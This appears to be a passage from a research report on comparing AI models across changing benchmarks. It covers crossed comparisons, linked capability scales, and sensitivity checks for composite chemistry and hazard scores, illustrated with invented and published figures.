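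Developers have a commercial reason to highlight gains on ordinary chemistry benchmarks, but they may prefer to report low scores on hazard benchmarks, because a low score can support releasing a model with fewer safeguards. By reporting results selectively, a developer could hide a real gain in hazardous knowledge. This is hard to check for chemistry in the Grok documents, because the only test of chemical knowledge in any of them is WMDP-Chem, which does not cover planning or troubleshooting.

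## How can a change of benchmark be told apart from a change in the model?

The simplest way is to test both models on both benchmarks. Suppose a developer replaces its chemistry benchmark between two releases. It reported 80% for the old model on the old benchmark and now reports 62% for the new model on the new one, an apparent fall of 18 points. Evaluators then run the two missing tests:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
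|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 45% |
| New model | 84% | 62% |
| Gain | 4 points | 17 points |

The new model scores higher than the old one on both benchmarks. The reported score fell only because the new benchmark is harder. The old model scores 35 points lower on it than on the old benchmark, and the new model scores 22 points lower.

### Why the two gains differ

The score curve is flatter at 80% than at 45%, but this accounts for only part of the difference. On the new benchmark, the odds of a correct answer doubled, from about 0.8:1 to about 1.6:1. If the two benchmarks had the same slope, the odds on the old one would also have doubled, from 4:1 to about 8:1, and the new model would have scored 89% instead of 84%.

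A wider mix of easy and hard items in the old benchmark could account for the missing 5 points, because the mix would lower that benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a real example from the organisation's capability index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. Yet a model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would be expected to go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

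Wrong answer keys could have a similar effect. If they kept every model below about 88% on the old benchmark, both models would be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear, and a 4-point gain there would be equivalent to the 17-point gain on the new benchmark. With 400 items in each benchmark, and treating the runs as independent, a mismatch this large would also turn up by chance about once in 14 comparisons. Or the new model may really have improved more at whatever the new benchmark tests, such as planning an experiment, than at recalling facts.

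These explanations imply different things about what the model can do, so evaluators should publish both gains. Reporting only the 4-point gain would make the new model look like a minor update, while reporting only the 17-point gain would hide how little had changed on the older material. The old benchmark also allows the new model to be compared with every earlier model tested on it.

OpenAI published MedChemBench scores for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the September and November versions of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra led by 2 points in September and by 24 in November. Saturation can't explain the difference, since all four scores lie between 47% and 84%. GPT-6 Astra's odds of earning credit were 8% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in September and about three and a half times as high in November. The two versions very probably reward different skills, so neither gap measures GPT-6 Astra's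 overall improvement in medicinal chemistry.

### Crossed comparisons in practice

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) compared the same models on an old and a new version of a benchmark of laboratory research in biology. The new version mostly replaces multiple choice with open answers, and in many tasks the model has to find the right paper or file itself. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the new version, depending on the model and the type of task. The drop varies too much to convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed number.

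METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, made a more elaborate comparison when it revised its measure of "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model has a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and changed its testing software at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software.

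| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new tasks. The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes with the old software and by 41 minutes with the new software. The estimates are very uncertain (o3's 94-minute estimate has a range of 49 to 171 minutes), but METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

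Revising the tasks also changed the gaps between models. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 16 times GPT-4's under the old method and 59 times under the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would give 25 times, which matches neither. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

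METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Chemistry evaluators also can't re-test an old model once a company withdraws it, and outsiders can't run private benchmarks such as Chemistry QA or DualChem on any model.

### Linking

Linking fills such gaps with scores that already exist. In the invented example, suppose nobody had run the new model on the old benchmark. The old model has scores on both benchmarks, so those scores can be used to relate one benchmark to the other.

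If both benchmarks have a slope of 2, the old model's 80% on the old benchmark puts its capability 0.69 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 45% on the new benchmark puts it 0.10 units below that one's. The new benchmark is therefore 0.79 units harder. The new model's 62% on the new benchmark puts it 0.24 units above that benchmark's difficulty, or about 1.04 units above the old one's. The score curve then predicts that the new model would get 89% on the old benchmark. Its actual score in the example was 84%, so a link based on one model and guessed slopes can easily be off by 5 points.

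With all four scores, the slopes can be calculated instead of guessed, but no data are left to test the method. The two capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes are six unknowns. Choosing a zero and a unit for the scale settles two of them, and the four scores determine the other four exactly. The curve would therefore fit these scores perfectly even if a single capability described the models poorly.

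Ho and colleagues solved this by using far more data. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and others came from outside sources, whose settings vary.

Their program starts by giving every model a capability of 0 and every benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. It predicts each of the 1,324 scores from the curve, compares the predictions with the actual scores, and adjusts all the numbers together to make this total as small as possible:

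Σ (actual score − σ(α(C − D)))² + a small penalty for large values of C, D and α

This is a least-squares fit. Because the errors are squared, one prediction that is wrong by 20 points adds as much to the total as four that are wrong by 10. The penalty, called regularisation, makes it less likely that a few odd scores will lead to extreme estimates of capability or difficulty.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. So would doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore use the benchmark WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as an anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each, which is enough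 data to show if the curve fits badly.

Epoch AI anchors its current index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. The anchors have no range because their values are set by definition. The range for any other model describes its position relative to them.

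Ho and colleagues also used their scale to measure the pace of progress, and found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, they found a false acceleration 38% of the time on average. A linked scale is therefore better for comparing two models than for showing that progress has suddenly sped up.

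### When links fail

Benchmarks can be linked reliably only if enough models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose one group of models were tested only on school chemistry and another only on research-level chemistry. Adding one unit to every capability and difficulty estimate in one group would not change any predicted score, so the scores could not be used to compare the two groups. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

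A single shared model can link the groups, but its peculiarities distort the comparison. If its developer had trained it heavily on school exams, the school tests would look easier than they are, and every model that took only those tests would look weaker than it is. Using several shared models from different developers would partly cancel out these distortions.

Overlap also helps little if the shared scores lie on the flat parts of the curve. With a slope of 2, a 2-point error in a score near 50% moves the capability estimate by 0.04 units, or less than a month of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues found. Near 95%, the same error moves it by about 0.2 to 0.3 units, or four to six months. At the low end of the curve, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

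Epoch AI now includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. ChemInsight's depth scores would count toward that requirement for at most one of the ten models, because the other nine scored below 10%.

Analysts' small decisions matter more when a benchmark is near saturation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation. With no change to the models or their answers, correcting it cut the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier ones.

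### One ability or several?

Linking with one capability number per model works only if that number predicts most scores reasonably well, which it generally does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that scores on 14 benchmarks tended to rise together across 39 models.

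Some of this agreement is to be expected, because Krakauer's models date from 2019 to 2025 and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about benchmarks with few scores spread over several years. People choosing between two current models need to know whether benchmarks agree about models of similar strength, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that estimates of ability agreed strongly across the simpler benchmarks that developers use during early training, but less well across four harder ones, including two sets of competition mathematics problems.

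The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, links results at the level of individual items. It gives each item its own difficulty and assumes all items have the same slope. CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999.

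Opus 4.6's large lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the general scale did not appear on the two science benchmarks. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. Opus 4.6's overall lead came largely from cybersecurity, programming and abstract puzzles, so estimating the models' scientific ability from the general scale would suggest a larger difference than the science benchmarks show.

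#### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find out what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability.

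The other sum was barely distinguishable from noise. Doing well at tasks such as operating a computer raised a model's rank on it, while doing well at understanding video and at very hard mathematics lowered it. The five highest-ranked models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI had filled the gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

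Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. The difference matters for hazardous chemistry because a developer might deliberately leave it out of a model's training. If general ability comes mostly from training on many separate abilities, that model could be much worse at hazardous chemistry than its general score suggests.

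Researchers don't agree on how many abilities benchmark scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić from the same year, which found a single general factor. The number depends partly on which benchmarks are analysed. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyses 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety collection. Ai2 found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, and says that another mix of benchmarks could produce different ones.

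Ai2's analysis included WMDP, the hazard benchmark that includes WMDP-Chem. Ai2 scored it in reverse, crediting models for failing to give the hazardous answer. Those scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and 0.21 with safety, so models that reasoned better generally did better on the hazardous questions. This suggests that hazardous knowledge rose with general capability in models released up to March 2025. However, the result combines chemistry with biology and cybersecurity, and chemistry alone could look different.

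#### Four abilities

A Bayesian extension of the Epoch index, also from 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one. In simplified form, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The four abilities are abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the kind of question-answering found in older benchmarks. WMDP-Chem is one of the benchmarks that best define the scientific ability, but so are WMDP's biology questions and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A model's score for this ability is therefore far from a chemistry score.

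The four-ability version predicted held-back scores better than the single index did, but the table of scores was only 6% full, and at first repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got a consistent set by assuming that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to be better than previous ones. The second assumption is a drawback for anyone trying to find out whether a new model has improved, although enough data can override it. Even with both assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

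Adding the abilities together also lets a strong one make up for a weak one. This assumption is doubtful for ChemInsight's SMILES questions, where understanding the reaction can't make up for failing to write the structure correctly. A version that required every ability at once would suit such questions better, but the researchers couldn't get stable results from it.

### What a chemistry scale would need

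Nobody appears to have published a linked scale for chemistry. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. It then re-estimates the capability of each model that has at least two scores in the subject, using only those scores. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

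Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for a chemistry scale. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and repeated the whole fit before estimating the models' scores. A chemistry scale built the same way would show which models are unusually good or bad at chemistry for their general level. It would not show whether models were improving faster at chemistry than at other subjects, because Epoch AI scales the scores in every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

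Chemistry doesn't yet have enough overlapping results. The ML-JKU leaderboard has 21 scores, from seven entries on three benchmarks, so no model reaches Epoch AI's minimum of four scores from this leaderboard alone. The ChemInsight result gives Qwen3-Think-235B a fourth score, but the model's 9.2% on Ether0 is below the 10% limit.

Baranwal and Vyas compared the difficulty of chemistry benchmarks by the average accuracy of the models tested on each. This is simpler than linking, but unless the same models are run on every benchmark, a benchmark run mostly on weak models will look harder than it is. Their 40 open models would be a useful starting point for linking, because anyone can still run them on ChemBench, ChemIQ or QCBench. Many are probably too weak for the hardest benchmarks, so linking those would require newer open models. If 20 open models were run on six chemistry benchmarks with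 the same tools and reasoning effort, the 120 scores would be enough to estimate the 30 unknowns of a one-ability scale and check how well it fits.

Published averages would not be enough, because a fit that treated QCBench and ChemBench as independent would count their shared problems twice. Ho and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own method, where splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight. Entering ChemBench's nine topics separately would increase its weight about ninefold. With results for individual items, evaluators could count each item once, but few such results are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemX* shows a complete table for a benchmark on extracting chemical information, but it covers only three models and 143 items.

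The scale might also need more than one number per model. Hu and colleagues divide chemistry into six abilities, and the ranking of their ten models often changed from one ability to another. Estimating all six for every model would require 60 numbers for the models alone, which is too many for the available data. It would be better to start by fitting one ability to some of the scores, then add another only if it clearly improved predictions of the rest.

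A hazard scale would have to be separate from one for general chemical skill, and it would have to record refusals separately from wrong answers. It would be harder to build than the general one, because outsiders can run WMDP-Chem but not DualChem. The nearest equivalent is in biology, where *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed hazard benchmarks task by task. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk, and averaging over all the tasks would understate those gains.

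## How are composite scores checked for dependence on the benchmarks included?

A linked chemistry scale would produce a composite score, which is one number computed from several benchmarks. Its makers would have to decide which benchmarks to include and how much each should count, and other people could reasonably decide differently. A sensitivity analysis shows how much those decisions matter. Take an invented composite of four chemistry benchmarks, on which a new model replaces an old one:

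| Benchmark | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| Reasoning | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Design | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Troubleshooting | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| Average | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The new model looks slightly better at chemistry, although two of its four scores fell. The same eight scores can also give other results:

| Calculation | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
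| Without recall | 50.7 | 54.7 | +4.0 |
| Without reasoning | 60.0 | 60.7 | +0.7 |
| Without design | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Without troubleshooting | 66.0 | 69.3 | +3.3 |
| Recall 60% of the weight, the others 13.3% each | 73.1 | 72.3 | −0.8 |

### Leaving out one benchmark

The first four rows show a leave-one-out check, in which the evaluator removes each benchmark in turn and recomputes the composite from the rest. The gain ranges from 0 to 4 points, and it is 0 when the design benchmark is removed. If the design questions leaked into the new model's training data, the composite would give no evidence of improvement.

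On the ML-JKU leaderboard, an equal-weight average of scores on ChemIQ, SymMolic and Ether0 puts gpt-oss-120b at high effort first with 47% and Qwen3-Think-235B second with 42%. Dropping either SymMolic or Ether0 leaves the order of all seven entries unchanged. Dropping ChemIQ moves Qwen3-Think-235B to third place and swaps another pair further down. ChemIQ affects the ranking most partly because its scores are the most spread out, covering 45 points compared with 16 for Ether0.

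When more models are ranked, leaving out one benchmark can change more positions. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Leaving out one of them, MMLU-Pro, barely changed the ranking as a whole. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so only about 2.7% of model pairs changed order. With more than 10 million pairs, however, that is some 280,000 reversals. The leading model dropped to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

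Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, left out each of nine AI agent benchmarks in turn and refitted their whole statistical model each time. They measured reliability, which is how much of the variation in the AI models' measured standing reflects lasting differences between them. Most omissions made little difference. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific computing benchmark, lowered the estimated reliability most. It has only 45 of the 1,117 tasks but separates strong models from weak ones unusually well. The results were more stable when the researchers left out one of the 54 AI models instead, because each model resembles many others, while a good benchmark may have no substitute.

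Leaving out a benchmark also avoids comparing it partly with itself. Epoch AI found that correlations between individual benchmarks and its capability index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but those benchmarks are inputs to the index. Even four uncorrelated benchmarks with equally spread scores would each have a correlation of 0.5 with their average. Comparing each benchmark with a composite of the others is a fairer test.

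Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Benchmark Health Index*, which ranks 158 benchmarks instead of models. When they judged a benchmark, they estimated the models' strength only from the other benchmarks. Their index has three components: how well a benchmark separates models, how far it is from saturation, and how many capable models have results on it. Removing any one component moved the benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average, and by as many as 82. Changing the cut-off for what counts as a real difference between two models had much less effect, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.96 or more with the original.

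### Random subsets

Leave-one-out checks remove only one benchmark at a time. A stricter test drops several benchmarks at random and repeats this many times. With only four benchmarks, an evaluator can test every combination. In the invented composite, the six possible pairs give changes from −3 (recall and troubleshooting) to +7 (reasoning and design), and the new model is ahead in five of them.

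Ho and colleagues drew 100 random selections from their benchmarks and refitted their linked scale to each. In the main analysis, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year. Across the 100 selections, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. At those rates, half a unit of capability would represent 9 to 14 months of progress. The general pace of improvement evidently does not depend on one or two benchmarks. The researchers do not say how many benchmarks each selection dropped, which affects the width of the range.

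The main analysis covers models released since 2023. When the researchers added about 100 scores from earlier models, the estimated pace fell to 0.42 units a year, just below the range that held 95% of the estimates from the random selections. A composite can therefore be fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks and still depend on which models and years it covers.

The random selections also tell us little about chemistry, because they all come from the same pool, which contains no benchmark devoted to the subject. Some of its general benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU, include chemistry questions, but these make up a small part of the pool. If models had improved twice as fast in chemistry as in mathematics, the 100 selections would hardly have shown the difference.

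### Subsets chosen for a reason

Evaluators can also split the benchmarks by a suspected bias instead of drawing them at random. Developers might train their models to do well on the benchmarks they report, or report only their good results. Ho and colleagues therefore compared benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score with those for which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. That left nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks.

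Models measured 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and compared them. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of the random splits produced a gap as large as the real one, so the difference is not statistically significant. This lack of significance is only weak evidence that developers don't game benchmarks, because a comparison of 19 benchmarks would miss all but a large effect. The definition of "reported" is also loose, since it includes benchmarks that only one developer used.

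A more dramatic case comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' scale as though they were models. With every benchmark included, average people ranked above experts in their own fields. The lab then removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones, and the expected order appeared:

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
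| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

The strange result arose because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy but AI models long found hard. The scale rates questions by how hard they are for models, so average people got high scores for answering questions that almost anyone can answer. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests, so their scores were low. Average people had not taken those hard tests, so their scores didn't reflect how badly they would do on them.

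The lab had a good reason for removing those benchmarks, but the plausible ranking that resulted doesn't independently confirm the choice, because everyone already knew which order to expect. Most of the groups have only two to four scores each. The lab's finding that models reached expert level in 2025 relies on this filtered scale, on which experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a capability of 2.54. Chemists would have the same difficulty putting human baselines on a common scale, since the students who took SUPERChem and the chemists who took ChemBench answered entirely different questions.

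Readers could run some of these checks themselves if the makers of an index let them choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI said in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to let users select their own subset.

### Weights

A plain average also involves a choice of weights, because it counts every benchmark equally. In the invented composite, suppose recall has a weight of w and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally. The change from the old model to the new one is then

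−4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 8w

The new model is ahead as long as recall counts for less than half of the composite score. If recall counts for 60%, the new model's 2-point gain becomes a 0.8-point loss. If all possible sets of weights for the four benchmarks are equally likely, the new model leads in 78% of them. Reporting that percentage would be more informative than reporting the 2-point gain alone.

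Sha and Zhao recalculated the Open LLM Leaderboard rankings with 10,000 random sets of benchmark weights. A different model took first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once. That share was 12% when the weights were close to equal and 63% when they were very uneven. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark.

The two researchers also tried every set of four benchmarks out of the six. The ranking from the best set had a correlation of 0.943 with the full ranking. For the worst set the correlation was 0.764, meaning about 12% of model pairs changed order. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the weights do. That may well be true, but the two effects are hard to compare because they measured the effect of the weights mainly by how often the leader changed and the effect of the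 subsets by rank correlation.

A benchmark's weight can also depend on how many questions it has. Suppose the four invented benchmarks have 2,000 questions on recall, 500 on reasoning, 100 on design and 50 on troubleshooting. If an evaluator pooled all 2,650 questions and scored models by the share they answered correctly, recall would have 75% of the weight. The old model would score 80.4% and the new one 78.8%, so the 2-point gain would become a 1.6-point loss.

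Giving each benchmark equal weight avoids this but makes the composite noisier. As *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out, the sampling error of an equal-weight composite comes mostly from its smallest benchmark. With the sizes above, and treating the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the 2-point gain is

¼ × √(1.1² + 3.0² + 7.0² + 9.8²) ≈ 3.1 points

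where the four numbers are the standard errors for recall, reasoning, design and troubleshooting. The 50 troubleshooting questions account for about 62% of the variance. Real chemistry benchmarks differ in size by at least as much, from 99 problems in MedChemBench to 2,788 questions in ChemBench. Adding questions to the smallest benchmark would usually do more for such a composite than adding them to the largest.

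A single benchmark also implicitly weights topics, since it has more questions on some than on others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* labelled the questions in dozens of benchmarks by subject and found that 65.1% of the English ones fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. When the researchers varied the mix of subjects, a typical model's average accuracy in English varied by 3.4 percentage points. In the invented composite, a shift of that size in one model's score would be enough to erase the gain.

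### Redundancy

Two benchmarks that measure the same ability give that ability double weight. If the invented composite included a second recall benchmark on which each model matched its score on the first, the average gain would shrink from 2 points to 0.8. A third such benchmark would reduce it to zero. The composite would look more thorough with six benchmarks instead of four, even though the models would be the same.

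Evaluators can look for redundancy by checking how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which examines benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, tests how well each benchmark's results can be predicted from all the others together. A benchmark whose results can be predicted almost perfectly adds little new information. One whose results can't be predicted may measure a distinct skill or may just be noisy, so evaluators should check that its results are repeatable before giving it more weight.

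Sha and Zhao measure redundancy across a whole set of benchmarks. Their method splits the differences between models into independent patterns, such as "better at everything" or "better at mathematics but worse at following instructions", and finds the share λ of the total variation that each pattern accounts for. The effective number of dimensions is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

The result is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation and 6 if six patterns account for a sixth each. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest pattern accounted for 75.6% of the variation, and the result was 1.7. The six benchmarks therefore provided slightly less information than two independent ones would. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

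MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including chemistry. Sha and Zhao found that the subject scores behaved almost as a single measure, with 1.1 effective dimensions and an average correlation of 0.95 between subjects. A developer who listed the chemistry, biology and physics scores separately would therefore provide little more evidence than one of those scores alone.

Chemistry as a whole may still be separable from general ability. At the level of individual questions, MMLU-Pro had 6.8 effective dimensions, or about 4 after correcting for inflation from right-or-wrong scoring. Models differ in which questions they get right, but averaging over a subject hides most of those differences. MMLU-Pro also consists of exam-style questions, so it can't show whether planning a synthesis or interpreting a failed experiment would follow the same pattern.

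Redundancy also depends on which models are in the comparison. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that were better at one test tended to be worse at the other. The correlation is positive in the full set because large models beat small ones on both tests.

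When two benchmarks pull in opposite directions like this, no average can represent both well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, the best weighted average of them can have a correlation of at most

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

with both at once. For ρ = −0.64 this is 0.42, and for ρ = 0.96 it is 0.99. If chemical recall and experimental design turned out to be negatively correlated among the leading models, a composite of the two would be a poor guide to either.

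Estimating how much chemistry benchmarks overlap in what they measure would require results from many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined whether eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam, including chemistry, measure different abilities. With 29 models and 428 questions, the researchers could not validly run confirmatory factor analysis, the standard method, so they used rougher comparisons. The ChemX table includes only three models, which would be far too few to estimate this overlap.

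### Anchors

Scores on a linked scale could also depend on the choice of anchor. In principle, changing the anchor is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes every number but not which day was warmer. To confirm this, Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande as the anchor with other benchmarks in turn, and also tried fixing the values of two models instead. The estimates usually changed very little. Some variation is expected because their fitting method penalizes large values, and which values are large depends on the scale.

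Epoch AI anchors its index on two models, so the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is always 20 points, even if new benchmarks suggest that the two are closer together than previously thought. If new data shrank the underlying gap by a tenth, a third model that had been 10 points above GPT-5 would appear about 11 points above it, even though its estimated underlying lead over GPT-5 had not changed.

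Epoch AI also fits all the scores together, so adding results for other models can change an old model's index value. Comparing a new model's value from this month with an old model's value published last year may therefore mix two versions of the scale, so both values should come from the same fit.

### Stable trends and unstable rankings

Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress stayed steady across random sets of benchmarks, while Sha and Zhao found that the top place on a leaderboard changed with the weights. These results are compatible because one concerns much larger differences than the other.

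Suppose a composite averages nine benchmarks, and the gap between any two models varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average gap over nine randomly chosen benchmarks then has a standard error of 6/√9, or 2 points. A model that is truly 20 points better than one from a few years ago will practically always score higher, but a model that is truly 1 point better than its closest rival will score lower on about 31% of such composites.

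The leading models usually have similar scores. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. If two of them swap places, the trend line hardly moves, because it depends on how capable the best models were at each date, not which company made them.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether rankings change when models are scored only on questions with little bias for or against particular model families. A question is biased against a family if its models find it unexpectedly hard given their overall ability. The researchers used half of the models to find questions with little bias, then re-scored the other half on those questions, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings stayed much the same,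 with correlations between 0.900 and 0.948 on five benchmarks. But on four of the five, between 31% and 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order. Random selections of questions with the same mix reversed far fewer pairs on those four, so chance alone does not explain the result. On the fifth benchmark, reversals were no more common than with random selections.

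Models with nearly equal overall scores can also differ considerably on individual subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared pairs of models whose overall accuracy was within 5 points. The median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the two models typically differed by 4.7 points within individual subjects. In almost 30% of all model pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports.

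Using more kinds of benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of their model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. A chemistry composite with 100 questions on each of four skills would therefore probably rank models by general chemical ability better than one with 400 questions on recall.

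### Benchmarks that nobody has built

All of these checks use only existing scores. Leaving out the troubleshooting benchmark shows how much it affects the composite, but the same check can't be done for a benchmark that nobody has built. Random selections can show how results vary among available benchmarks, but those benchmarks aren't a random sample of all the tasks that matter. People tend to build tests that they can write and mark cheaply, so a skill that is expensive to test will be missing from every selection. The range of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year therefore leaves out the uncertainty from missing benchmarks, and the existing scores can't show how large that uncertainty is.

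Hardy and colleagues note that their leave-one-out results don't show that the method could predict an arbitrary future benchmark. As a harder test, they compared their model ranking with results on four agent benchmarks that they had not used to produce it. Their statistical estimates agreed with those results better than a plain average did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive for any single benchmark. The four outside benchmarks were also fairly similar to the original nine.

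Evaluators can calculate what result on a missing benchmark would change their conclusion. The four changes in the invented composite add up to +8, so a fifth benchmark with equal weight would cancel the gain if the new model scored 8 points lower on it than the old one. The largest drop on the existing four was 4 points. But if the missing benchmark tested something quite different, such as reading spectra or working with real equipment, the existing scores would be little help in judging whether an 8-point drop was likely.

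## How do published risk levels depend on the benchmark chosen?

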